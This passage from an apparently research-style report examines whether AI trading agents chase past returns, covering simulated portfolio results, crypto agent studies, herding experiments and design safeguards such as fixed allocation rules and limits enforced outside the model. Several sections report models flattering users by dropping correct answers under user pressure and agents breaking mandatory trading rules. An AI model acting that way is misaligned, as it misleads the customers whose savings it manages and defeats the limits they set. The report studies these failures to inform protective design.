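portfolio return = return common to all stocks + return from style + return from stock selection

Style covers nine characteristics, including momentum and volatility. If volatile stocks do well and a portfolio holds many of them, the gain counts as style. Selection is the return that remains, and it measures whether the model's stocks did better than others with the same characteristics. The trial ran from January 2024 to April 2026, and the index of large Chinese stocks rose by 36.92% over that period. The table shows five of the ten models, with returns in percentage points.

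| Model | Common | Style | Selection | Total | Turnover per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 | 70.3 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 | 51.8 | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 | 36.9 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 | 23.4 | 101 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 | 85 |

Style added at least 11 points to every model's return, so a preference for volatile, recently moving stocks did not hurt in this period. Selection lowered returns for nine of the ten models. The four models that traded most had the four lowest returns. The simulator charges 0.05% for a purchase and 0.15% for a sale, so replacing a whole portfolio 100 times costs about 20% of its value.

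Wang reached a similar conclusion for US stocks. In 91 simulated runs covering 2020, 2022 and most of 2026, no model showed statistically significant skill. Exposure to the market and to investment styles accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, and random stocks from the same sectors would have done about as well as the ones the agents traded. *Generative AI-enhanced Sector-based Investment Portfolio Construction* (2025) found that portfolios built by language models were competitive in stable periods but did worse under market stress.

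Luck made a large difference too. Pairs of Wang's runs with the same model in the same period, differing only in their random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. A customer who adds money because her agent has had a few good months may well be responding to luck.

### Buying after rises, selling after falls

The agents in Wang's trial had particularly bad timing in the crash of 2020. On average, they held 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February and 14% at its low in March. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they held 42%. A client who traded this way would have a poor money-weighted return from stocks, whichever ones she picked.

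The prompts may have contributed, because they described market conditions and labeled some of them "risk-off". Selling in a crash can also be a reasonable way to limit losses, and this was only one crash. But a simple trend-following rule, which also buys stocks that have risen, gained 67.4% in 2020 and 19.0% in 2026, more than any of the agents. That rule set out in advance when to buy and sell. Another such rule, however, which bought stocks when they passed their 20-day high, lost 6.5% in 2026.

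The evidence on selling individual stocks is mixed. Wang's agents tended to sell those furthest below their highest price of the past year, and the stocks they sold then beat the market by 0.32% over the next five days. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, a 2026 study of simulated traders, language models were too quick to sell stocks that had risen since they bought them. That habit would reduce a portfolio's holdings of recent winners, but an agent with it could still buy other stocks because they had gone up.

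The evidence closest to real customers' accounts comes from crypto. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) analyzed two groups of agents run by their own research lab. In the first, 3,505 accounts that users had funded with real money traded 12 memecoins for 21 days in early 2026. In the second, more than 500 agents created by users traded leveraged contracts between June and August, most of them using pretend money at live prices.

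Agents in the second group opened positions after a price had risen by more than 0.75% in an hour 2.46 times as often as they would have with random timing. Prices had risen by 1.37% on average in the four hours before an agent entered, and were roughly flat over the next four. The real-money accounts showed the same pattern, and their results were slightly worse the more a coin had already risen. This is return chasing, though over hours instead of years.

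The agents' software seems to have caused some of the return chasing. Each agent saw a list of the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded contracts. These nine accounted for 46.5% of new positions, compared with the 8.9% expected from random choice. Agents chose the third-biggest gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which had just missed the list but was otherwise very similar. Some users had also asked for momentum strategies, so their agents were following instructions when they bought after a rise.

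Barton and colleagues compared the second group with human traders on the same exchange. Over four days in August, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% of the humans'. Over a week, 15% of the agents' accounts were in profit, compared with 53% of the humans'. The human sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which could over-represent successful traders. The comparison also doesn't include how often the humans bought after a rise, so it is unclear whether the agents chased returns more than the humans did.

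### The missing study of customers' accounts

Nobody appears to have measured return chasing in ordinary brokerage accounts run by AI agents the way Linnainmaa and colleagues measured it for Canadian advisers. The AI studies use other measures, such as momentum exposure, trading volume or price changes over a few hours, so their results can't be compared directly with the advisers' scores.

Brokers already have most of the necessary data. Researchers would need the customers' instructions as well as their trades, because a customer may have told the agent to buy rising AI stocks. They could also compare each agent's purchases with the customer's own purchases in other accounts.

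The most useful customers to study might be those whose agent changed models because a supplier withdrew the old one. Like the Canadian clients whose advisers retired, these customers would not have chosen when to switch. If their purchases shifted toward recent winners while their instructions stayed the same, the new model would be the most likely cause.

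## How could an AI agent make return chasing worse than a human adviser does?

An AI agent could do its customer more harm than a human adviser would, even if it is no more biased toward chasing returns. It may be quicker to agree with the customer, it can trade far more often, and a single model can manage money for thousands of people at once. Researchers have tested parts of this in laboratories and simulations, with mixed results. Nobody seems to have compared agents with human advisers who serve similar clients.

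### The client asks for last year's winner

Suppose a customer tells her agent to put $10,000 into a technology fund that gained 40% last year. A deferential agent would just buy the fund, whereas a good human adviser would ask why she wants it and might say that one good year is weak evidence about the next.

Language models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers may reinforce this by accident, because they train models partly on users' ratings and people like being agreed with. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic answers made users trust a model more.

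*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who plans to borrow $50,000 to invest in cryptocurrency. The model objects, but after he replies that he has done his research and only wants help finding a good rate, it drops its objection and suggests lenders. The example doesn't show how common this behavior is.

*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy on questions with known answers about company filings. When a user disputed a correct answer, most of the eight models lost little or moderate accuracy. They did much worse when the prompt described the user's beliefs and past behavior in a way that favored a wrong answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 24%. GPT-5.2 acknowledged the influence of the user description in only 26% of cases.

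A trading agent often has such information, since it can read the customer's past orders and may remember earlier conversations. If she has always bought rising technology stocks, the agent may treat that as a preference to satisfy. But Zhao and colleagues wrote each description to contradict the right answer, which is a harsher test than most real histories would be. For seven of the eight models, the damage was also smaller when the information came from a memory tool instead of the prompt.

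Models also defer to other people's opinions. *Fin-Bias* (2026) used 8,868 analysts' reports and found that models' investment ratings moved toward the analyst's rating when the report included one, even if the researchers had replaced it with a fake. An agent that reads enthusiastic reports about a stock that has soared may therefore rate the stock more favorably.

However, sycophantic advice doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 US adults decisions from a set of 30, such as how to divide money between a savings account and a stock fund. Participants first said which way they leaned. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, and everyone made a final choice.

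The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% had predicted the opposite. The chatbot still supplied some facts and counterarguments, and participants seem to have adjusted for its flattery. A version instructed to be more supportive reduced this convergence but did not push people further apart than having no chat. Users also found that version less useful, so companies may have little reason to make their models more sycophantic.

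This is good evidence against assuming that an agreeable chatbot will make its users more extreme. It is less reassuring for an agent that trades without approval, because the customer may never see the counterarguments. An agent that merely agreed with a customer's return chasing would not necessarily be worse than a human adviser, since the advisers in the Boston audit encouraged clients who chased returns.

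### A sensible forecast and a bad purchase

An agent can also judge an investment correctly and still make the wrong choice. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026), eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, chose repeatedly between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. The stock was either good, paying $10 three times out of four, or bad, paying $10 one time in four. The models weren't told which kind it was, but after every choice they saw the stock's result and estimated the probability that the stock was good.

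If that probability is *p*, the stock's average payoff in dollars is 10*p* − 5. The stock therefore beats the bond only when *p* is above 0.8.

Before each choice, the model described the past events that a picture called to mind. The pictures ranged from happy scenes to murders, and the model was told that they had nothing to do with the investment. Zheng ranked them in ten groups from most negative to most positive. Each step up the ranking raised the chance of choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points, or about 15 points from the lowest group to the highest. The models' stated probabilities barely changed and stayed close to the correct ones.

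The models also chose the stock more often after it had just paid $10, even when Zheng controlled for their stated probabilities. This is very close to return chasing. Telling the models to use only their stated probability did not close the gap between their beliefs and choices, and a large gap remained when Zheng removed the pictures.

The pictures had less effect on the GPT-5 models, and an agent placing stock orders will rarely see pictures of a crime scene beforehand. But the result weakens the argument that better forecasts will fix AI agents' trading. An agent could tell its customer that last year's return means little and then buy last year's best performer anyway.

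### More chances to react

An AI agent that checks prices every trading day has about 250 chances a year to react to recent returns, compared with four for an adviser who reviews a client's portfolio every quarter.

Suppose a human adviser checks a stock four times a year and an AI agent checks it 250 times a year, and both buy it whenever its return since the last check is more than two standard deviations above average. If returns follow a normal distribution, this happens in about 2.28% of checks. The adviser would buy the stock for this reason about once in eleven years (4 × 0.0228 = 0.09 times a year), while the agent would buy it almost six times a year (250 × 0.0228 = 5.7).

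Many agents check more often than that. In the real-money crypto trial that Barton and colleagues described, the software called the model 7.5 million times in 21 days for 3,505 accounts, or about 100 times per account per day. The agents showed no ability to predict which way prices would move.

Trading also costs money, even without a commission, because buyers usually pay slightly more than sellers receive. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) estimates that a cost of 0.1% to 0.2% for buying and then selling can reduce the annual return of an agent that trades daily by 25 to 50 percentage points. Multiplying that cost by 250 trading days gives the same range for an agent that replaces its whole portfolio every day. With compounding, the agent would lose about 22% to 39% of its money. At the 9% daily turnover that Carlin and colleagues found in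 Claude's actively managed portfolios, trading would cost roughly 2 to 5 percentage points a year, which is still more than most human advisers charge.

But an agent can watch the market all day without trading, and how it makes decisions seems to matter more than how often it checks the market. *EvolveTrade* (2026) tested an agent that revises its strategy based on experience. The agent had lower turnover than two comparison agents in all six test periods, and in three settings it earned the best returns after costs of the language-model agents.

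Models may also be slow to revise their judgments. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the models tested preferred contrarian strategies to momentum and often kept their first judgment despite evidence against it. Such a model would not buy every stock that jumped, but it might keep a bad investment for too long. The preference for contrarian strategies seems to conflict with the extrapolation that Chen and colleagues and Gao and colleagues measured. The most likely explanation is that a model's preference between two written arguments is a poor predictor of what it does with a table of returns.

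### Training on a good year

A developer who trains or selects an agent for short-term profit may teach it to buy whatever rose during the test. Suppose technology stocks gain 30% in six months and other stocks gain 5%. One version of an agent keeps 80% of its money in technology and earns 25% (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5). Another keeps 20% in technology and earns 10%. Neither version can predict returns, but a developer who rewards profit will keep the first and discard the second. FINRA has given a related warning about badly designed reward functions.

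If a developer chooses an agent because it earned high returns during a boom, the customer gets an agent that in effect chases returns, even if it never looks at past returns itself. A human adviser can also learn the wrong lesson from a boom, but has usually worked through more than one kind of market.

Some evidence suggests that short tests are this unreliable. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* reports that the trading agent FinMem's published gain of 23.26% on Microsoft shares became a loss of 22.04% when other researchers used a slightly different period and included trading costs. Because they changed both at once, the comparison doesn't show how much the period alone mattered, but trading costs on a single stock would have to be very high to explain a difference of 45 points.

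A separate experiment by Zheng shows that the tone of the training material can affect an agent's choices. Zheng trained copies of GPT-4o mini on invented news stories about companies, either positive or negative. In the same stock-and-bond experiment, the copy trained on good news chose the stock 59% of the time and the copy trained on bad news 34%. Copies trained on restaurant reviews chose it 51% of the time if the reviews were positive and 42% if they were negative. Since even restaurant reviews changed how much risk the model took, two years of excited news about AI stocks probably can too.

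Most customers' agents, however, run on general-purpose models such as Claude or ChatGPT, which developers train for many tasks and not mainly for trading profit. The danger applies more to specialist trading agents and to customers who keep rewriting their instructions until the simulated returns look good. Training can also have the opposite effect, as Gao and colleagues showed when they used it to remove most of a model's extrapolation.

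### Choosing the agent with the best record

Customers can also chase the returns of agents themselves. Suppose 100 agents have no skill at all, and their yearly results vary independently around the benchmark with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Most will finish within 15 points of the benchmark, but a customer reading a ranking will look at the top. The best agent's average lead over the benchmark is approximately

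15 × [(1 − γ) × *z*(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × *z*(1 − 1/(*N* × *e*))]

Here *N* is the number of agents, γ is about 0.577 and *e* is about 2.718. A normally distributed result has probability *p* of being less than *z*(*p*) standard deviations above the mean. For 100 agents the two values of *z* are 2.33 and 2.68, so the lead is 15 × 2.53, or about 38 points. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same approximation to estimate how good the best of several trading strategies would look by luck.

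If the benchmark returned 8%, the top agent would advertise a gain of about 46%. Its expected advantage over the benchmark the following year would be zero before costs, the same as the last-place agent's. With 1,000 agents, the winner's lead over the benchmark would average about 49 points, so a bigger market would produce more impressive records without any improvement in skill.

Rankings also favor agents that take large risks. If returns had a standard deviation of 10 points for half of the 100 agents and 20 points for the other half, the winner would almost always come from the riskier half, so a customer who chose the top-ranked agent would usually get a volatile one.

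Barton and colleagues write that the research literature already evaluates trading agents largely by leaderboard profits over hours to days. These rankings can depend on technical details as well as luck. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) compared five strategies that used language models with seven conventional ones, changing only the assumptions about when and how orders went through. The ranking changed most in a short, volatile test with two assets.

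If agents differed in skill, a good record would be some evidence of it. Suppose their skill varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, in addition to the 15 points from luck. Skill then accounts for about 4% of the variance in one year's results (3² ÷ (3² + 15²)). On average, about 1.5 points of the winner's roughly 38-point lead would reflect skill. Choosing the winner would be slightly better than choosing at random, unless the winner also charged higher fees or traded more.

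The example also assumes that the agents' results are independent, but real agents often own the same stocks. If the correlation between their results were 0.75, the winner's lead over the average agent would halve, to about 19 points.

It is also unclear how many customers choose agents by their past returns. Robinhood's product offers a few models from two famous companies, and people who connect an outside agent may use the assistant they already pay for. But even pension committees with professional help hire managers largely on past performance, so it would be surprising if ordinary investors ignored a table of agents' profits.

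### Many customers, few models

Human advisers make different mistakes, some of which cancel out across the market. If a million customers use three or four models, their agents may all make the same mistake on the same day. They would push up the price of what they were buying, pay that higher price themselves, and perhaps try to sell at the same time later. Zheng makes a similar argument about how irrelevant context affects markets, which is that distortions peculiar to one user may cancel out, but those that come from a common model or interface do not.

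The most direct evidence comes from Zhang, who collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, between February and November 2026. The models did not communicate. When all three gave a Buy or Sell call on the same stock, which happened 189 times, they agreed on Buy 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after the market had fallen.

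The correlation between their errors (ρ) was 0.96. Zhang converts this into an effective number of independent opinions:

3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ) = 3 ÷ 2.92 = 1.03

A customer who consulted all three models would therefore have learned little more than by asking one. The majority answer was right 59.9% of the time, while independent models of the same accuracy would have achieved 64.9%.

These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. Zhang left out Hold recommendations, which could hide a good deal of disagreement. Across all recommendations, DeepSeek said to sell 27.5% of the time and Claude only 1.8%. The sample also contains just one major sell-off. More importantly, a model that recommends buying after a fall as readily as in a calm market is too optimistic about stocks, but it isn't chasing returns. The study is better evidence of shared errors in general than of a shared tendency to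 chase returns.

Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, found that seven older models favored some of the same stocks. The researchers varied the investor's budget, time horizon, risk tolerance and other details, and recorded which stocks each model recommended. Microsoft was among the three largest allocations for every model, and Apple was among the two largest for six of them. Qwen-Plus put 31.57% of all the money it allocated into Apple.

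Yet the overlap between any two models' full lists of stocks was never more than 0.39, where 1 would mean identical lists. The two findings are compatible because each stock on a list counts equally, whether the model recommended it once or thousands of times. The models differed mainly in the stocks they rarely recommended. Like the portfolios full of Nvidia, these results may reflect the stocks' fame as much as their past returns.

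Better models may not solve the problem. According to Zhang, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 300 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones made the most similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Zhang also cites a 2026 paper, *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and Synchronized Trading*, which found that orders for hard-to-analyze companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. That fits the theory, though markets also changed in many other ways over the same period.

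For now, agents probably control too little money to move the prices of large stocks. The $1.6 billion that Robinhood customers' agents had traded by mid-November is small compared with a single day's trading in US shares. Shares in small companies and memecoins are more vulnerable to price swings from agents' trades. Customers also give their agents different instructions, deposit money at different times and start with different holdings, which should spread out their trades.

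### Agents that ignored the crowd

Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists in the Federal Reserve System, provide the strongest evidence that AI agents could calm markets. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, they repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino (2009) had run with 32 finance professionals in London, with four language models in place of the professionals.

An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders trade it one at a time, and the price rises after purchases and falls after sales. Each trader sees the price, the earlier trades and a private clue about the asset's value that is right 70% of the time. Traders herd if they follow the majority of earlier trades regardless of their own clue.

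In one version, the price adjusts fully to each trade, and following one's own clue is always the best choice. In another, the price adjusts slowly, so it can still be too low after several purchases, and following the crowd can be profitable. The table compares the professionals with the average of the four models.

| Behavior | Professionals | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Followed their own clue, full price adjustment | 46% | 61% |
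| Followed their own clue, slow price adjustment | 51% | 97% |
| Made the same trade whatever the clue, full price adjustment | 19% | 9% |
| Made the same trade whatever the clue, slow price adjustment | 12% | 0% |

When the AI agents did ignore their clue, they always traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. This is a serious point against the fear that AI agents will herd, especially since the study compared them with professionals rather than students or novices.

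The agents' explanations make the result somewhat less impressive. In one round, the price had dropped to 15.52 after four sales and one purchase. An agent with an unfavorable clue calculated that the asset was worth 30 on average (a 30% chance of 100) and bought it. It overlooked that the sales were presumably based on other traders' clues. The agents avoided the herd partly because they ignored useful information about what others knew. When prices adjusted slowly, following the crowd would have been profitable in 37% of decisions, but the agents never did it.

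Hansen and Lee then told the agents when herding would be profitable. In the version with slow price adjustment, they now herded in 47% of decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. They still missed many profitable chances to herd, but a company that tunes its agents for profit could weaken their independence in the same way.

Small changes in presentation also affected decisions. When red marked a good clue and green a bad one, about a quarter of all decisions went directly against the clue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before.

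Hansen and Lee say they did not try to model a realistic market. They also distinguish herding, which means ignoring one's private information, from momentum, which concerns past prices. Their agents' willingness to buy after a fall is some evidence against return chasing, but those agents had a simple way to calculate what the asset was worth. Agents in real markets have no such method, and the models that extrapolated most clearly in other studies were given only past returns. The experiment also had no customer asking for last year's winner, no news feed full of popular stocks, and no ranking of agents by profit.

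The experiment also doesn't test what happens when many investors use the same model, which Hansen and Lee leave for future research. Each agent in the laboratory had its own clue, so agents that trusted their clues often made different trades. But customers' agents mostly read the same prices and news, so they could all buy the same stock on the same morning even if they ignored one another.

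## Which design measures keep an agent from chasing returns?

The most promising measure is to let a fixed rule, rather than the language model, decide how much of the client's money goes into each kind of investment. Instructions and further training both reduce extrapolation in forecasts, but models sometimes don't follow their instructions, and training can replace one error with another. Trading limits, waiting periods and approvals can catch some of the remaining errors. Most of the evidence comes from forecasts, simulations and an older robo-adviser, so it is unclear how much these measures would help clients who use trading agents.

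### Telling the model not to extrapolate

The simplest measure is an instruction, which a customer can add herself, but its wording matters. Chen and colleagues tried adding several instructions to their question about where the S&P 500 would go over the next six months. With no added instruction, the latest month's return had a weight of 9.17 in GPT-4o's forecasts. A general request to avoid human biases made little difference, but a request to apply an appropriate model lowered the weight to 7.61. These weights are on a different scale from the one for Qwen3-32B below.

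The best prompt summarized research by Greenwood and Shleifer, who found that investors expect recent returns to continue and that these expectations predict actual returns poorly. It also included an instruction for GPT-4o to consider whether the recent pattern was likely to reverse. The weight fell to 6.21, about 30% below the original, but remained statistically significant.

Gao and colleagues got a similar result when they asked Qwen3-32B to forecast individual stocks. Telling the model that it was "a sophisticated rational investor" slightly raised the weight on the latest month, from 0.394 to 0.430. Defining extrapolation bias and telling the model to avoid it cut the weight to 0.234. But the forecasts were no more useful than before, because stocks with higher forecasts still tended to do slightly worse than the others.

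An instruction about what to buy may work better than one about what to expect. Winder and colleagues told ChatGPT to avoid common mistakes "such as lack of diversification, cluster risks, and active management". Their measure of trend chasing, the share of the portfolio in the three most heavily traded stocks, fell to about the level of a world stock fund. The instruction didn't mention trends or past returns, so it presumably worked by moving money from single stocks into broad funds. About 80% of the stock investments were still American, and risk-adjusted returns did not improve.

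In that study, asking to pay no management fees did not change trend chasing. Asking for socially responsible investments reduced trend chasing but raised fees and concentrated the portfolio in utilities. A customer who fixes one problem with a prompt may therefore create another, and is unlikely to notice without analyzing the portfolio.

Agents also break clear instructions. In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five models trade stocks and crypto with pretend money for 30 days, making decisions every four hours. In one version of the trial, the models received written trading rules, and a program checked whether their decisions followed them. GPT-5.4 passed the checks on the mandatory rules only 68% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a limit that protects someone's savings has to hold every time.

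### Training the model on what happened next

Gao and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from Qwen3-32B by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They did this in five steps:

1. They recorded the original model's forecasts for 2016 to 2024 and kept this period out of the training.
2. They wrote training examples from 2001 to 2011. Each one paired a stock's returns over twelve months with its actual return in the following month.
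3. They froze the model's existing parameters and attached a small set of new ones.
4. They trained only the new parameters, checked the forecasts against data from 2012 to 2015, and stopped when these forecasts no longer improved.
5. They merged the new parameters into the model and repeated the test for 2016 to 2024.

A single month's return is mostly noise, so the model learns very little from any one example. Over thousands of examples the noise averages out, and the model learns what has typically followed a given history.

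The third step uses a technique called low-rank adaptation. Each layer of the model multiplies its input *x* by a large table of numbers, *W*. The technique adds a second term made from two much smaller tables, *A* and *B*:

output = *Wx* + *BAx*

If *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. If *A* has 16 rows and *B* has 16 columns, together they contain 160,000, or 0.6% as many. *B* starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. Leaving *W* unchanged lowers the risk that the model will lose its other abilities. The procedure cost a few hundred dollars.

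Training changed the weight on the latest month from 0.394 to −0.120. The model then correctly predicted that last month's winners would do worse than other stocks, but it overstated the reversal. For the earlier pair of stocks, one up 10% last month and one flat, it had forecast that the first would beat the second by 3.9 percentage points. After training, it forecast that the first would trail by 1.2 points. The actual deficit averaged about 0.5 points.

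So the model's bias shrank and reversed direction, and its error in this example fell from 4.4 points to 0.7. Reversals may have been stronger in the training years, which included the sharp rebound of 2009. An agent with this model would not chase last month's winners, but it might trade too much in last month's losers.

The fine-tuned model was also much too optimistic. It forecast an average gain of 2.9% a month, or about 41% a year, but the stocks returned 1.1% a month. The original model's average forecast had been correct. An agent that compared a 41% expected return with the interest on bonds would put almost everything in stocks, so this error could do more harm than the one the training removed.

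Training worked better on the artificial series, where the researchers could use the correct forecast as the answer in each example. After training, overreaction was no longer statistically significant at any level of persistence. But in the series without persistence, forecasts for two periods ahead still averaged about 6 when they should have averaged zero.

A broker or developer could use this method on an open model, but a customer who connects her usual assistant generally could not. Better forecasts also might not lead to better purchases. The models in Zheng's experiment estimated probabilities well and still favored the stock after it had just paid out. And if the best forecast is nearly the same for every stock, as these data suggest, investors don't need the model's forecasts to build a portfolio.

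### Letting a rule set the allocation

A developer can divide the work so that the language model's view of the market never affects the portfolio. The model talks to the client and records a few facts, such as when she will need the money and how large a loss she could bear. The client checks these facts, a fixed rule turns them into a target allocation, ordinary software places the trades, and the model explains the trades to her.

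Suppose a client has $100,000 invested at the rule's target of 60% stocks and 40% bonds. Stocks rise by 30% and bonds stay flat, so she has $78,000 in stocks and $118,000 in total. Under the rule, the agent sells $7,200 of stocks to return to 60%. An agent that chases returns might instead buy another $28,200 of stocks, raising their share to 90%. The table shows what happens next, ignoring taxes and trading costs.

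| Response to the rise | Amount in stocks | Loss if stocks fall 20% | Final value after the fall | Final value if stocks rise 20% instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell $7,200 | $70,800 | $14,160 | $103,840 | $132,160 |
| Do nothing | $78,000 | $15,600 | $102,400 | $133,600 |
| Buy $28,200 | $106,200 | $21,240 | $96,760 | $139,240 |

If stocks fall, the client with the chasing agent ends up with less than she started with, even though stocks are still up 4% over the two periods. If stocks keep rising, she does best. Rebalancing therefore doesn't guarantee a higher return, and it will lag in a long boom, but it keeps a client's risk at the level she chose, whatever recent returns have been. In a taxable account, selling stocks to rebalance also means paying tax on the profit. If the client bought all her stocks at the start, $1,662 of the $7,200 sale is profit, and a 15% tax on it would come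 to about $249.

The best-known study of robo-advisers only weakly supports the common claim that their automation reduces trend chasing. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018) studied a tool that an Indian broker introduced in 2015. The tool calculated a portfolio of individual stocks, and the client could make all the necessary trades with one click. The researchers measured trend chasing by counting how many of the five trading days before a purchase had been good days for the stock.

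Before clients used the tool, the average was 2.45 days out of five, which shows no sign of trend chasing. Afterwards it fell by about 0.03 days, or 1.2%. The fall was statistically significant, and D'Acunto and colleagues also found it when they compared clients who had used the tool during a call from their adviser with clients who had missed such a call. But it is tiny, and a five-day measure is weak evidence about people who buy last year's best fund. The tool had a much larger effect on diversification among clients who held only one or two stocks, who roughly doubled the number they owned. Trading fees rose by about 15% on average, mainly among clients who were already diversified.

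This tool also differed from the fixed rules described above because clients decided when to use it, and the typical user did so once. It calculated its portfolios from three years of past prices, and the researchers think it probably favored stocks that had risen a lot. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) proposes a newer robo-adviser with a similar weakness. It carefully learns the client's preferences but then chooses her portfolio using historical returns.

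A standard formula shows how past returns can get back in. For a choice between stocks and a safe asset, it sets

share in stocks = (expected stock return − safe return) ÷ (risk aversion × variance of stock returns)

For a client with a risk aversion of 3, a safe return of 2%, an expected stock return of 7%, and stock volatility of 16% a year (a variance of 0.0256), the formula puts 65% of her money in stocks. If the software replaces the 7% with the average of three good years, say 12%, the formula puts 130% in stocks, which is more than she has. Three years of data can't justify that change, because at this volatility a three-year average has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The rule should use long-run assumptions that someone reviews on a set date, or no return forecasts at all.

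The language model can also misjudge the client. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that web search made portfolios more alike across clients for three of the four models tested. Separating the tasks should help, because the client can correct a wrong retirement date much more easily than she can spot a portfolio that ignores the right one. *PreFER* (2026) suggests another way to learn what she wants, in which a robo-adviser proposes a portfolio, asks how well it suits her, updates its estimate of her risk aversion, and tries again. Her answers may still depend on recent market returns, so the software shouldn't ask again just because stocks have had a good year.

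Clients who trade heavily may benefit most from giving up some control. *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, a study of Vanguard's advisory service, found the largest benefits among people who had little investment experience, held a lot of cash, or traded heavily before they joined. Some of them were probably chasing returns, but they may have gained for other reasons, such as investing idle cash.

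### Limits the model cannot change

An investment policy is a written statement of the client's target allocation, her limits, and the grounds for changing them. This client's policy might keep stocks between 55% and 65% of her portfolio and list a new job, an inheritance or an earlier retirement as reasons to reconsider. It would not list a high recent return. She should agree to the policy before the agent starts trading, because she will find it harder to judge calmly after a 40% gain.

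Software has to enforce the policy, since models don't reliably follow written limits. In *BiasMix-Finance*, Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) asked three models to divide money among 16 ETFs for cautious, moderate and aggressive investors. They set limits on volatility, fees, concentration, and the share in any one fund or sector. Each prompt also contained a preference, such as a taste for technology or a fear of missing out on energy stocks. Between 48% and 86% of first drafts broke at least one limit, depending on the model and the prompting method. The limits for cautious investors were so tight that every draft for them failed.

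The researchers' software then replaced each failed draft with the closest portfolio that met all the limits. In essence, it minimized

(*w*₁ − *d*₁)² + (*w*₂ − *d*₂)² + … + (*w*₁₆ − *d*₁₆)²

where *d* is each fund's share in the draft and *w* its share in the corrected portfolio. After this step no portfolio broke a limit. But staying close to the draft also preserves any return chasing that fits within the limits. For one aggressive investor with a preference for technology, a model put 45% in a technology fund, which was exactly the maximum for a single fund. If the software moved failed drafts toward the client's target allocation instead, it would remove more of the chasing.

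Caps on single holdings don't fully prevent return chasing either. A 5% cap would have prevented ChatGPT from putting a fifth of a portfolio in Nvidia, but an agent could still buy twenty of last year's best stocks at 5% each. A cap on each sector would help if those stocks were all chip companies.

A turnover budget limits return chasing more directly. Suppose the client's policy allows purchases worth up to 20% of her portfolio each year. In the example above, the rule would buy $7,200 of bonds, or about 6% of her $118,000 portfolio, well within the budget. The chasing agent's purchase of $28,200 comes to 24%, so the software would block part of it. An agent could still chase slowly by buying the rest the following year. The budget also needs an exception for new deposits, and it should never stop her from selling when she needs cash.

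Waiting periods are most useful against chasing over hours or days. In the crypto trial by Barton and colleagues, where agents bought after a rise and prices then stayed roughly flat, waiting four hours would have cost the average buyer very little, and some of the reasons for buying would have disappeared. But a fund with the best return of the past year will usually still look excellent a week later, so a delay helps only if the client uses it to reconsider. No trial seems to have tested waiting periods for AI trading agents.

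Limits on losses need more care, because a rule that sells after a fall can lock in the loss and push prices down further. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) recommends loss limits that the model can't override, set for each stock, each sector and each day. But once many agents trade the same stock, a breached limit should stop the agent from trading rather than sell its position. In a simulation with 400 agents, hard limits and automatic safety actions together removed the crashes that the agents had caused or amplified. This is good evidence that the measures protect the market, but it doesn't show that the agents bought fewer recent winners.

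The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) also argues that such limits should operate outside the model's reasoning, and notes that researchers rarely describe them in enough detail for others to reproduce. Brokers would be well placed to enforce them. According to *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), US rules already require brokers to check each order's size and the credit behind it before it reaches the market. The software that runs these checks could also compare each order with the client's policy.

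### Approving each trade

Approval protects the client only if she reads what she approves, and people often don't. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the license agreement. A trade notice is much shorter and concerns the client's own money, so she will probably give it more attention, but she is unlikely to read the twentieth notice of the day as carefully as the first.

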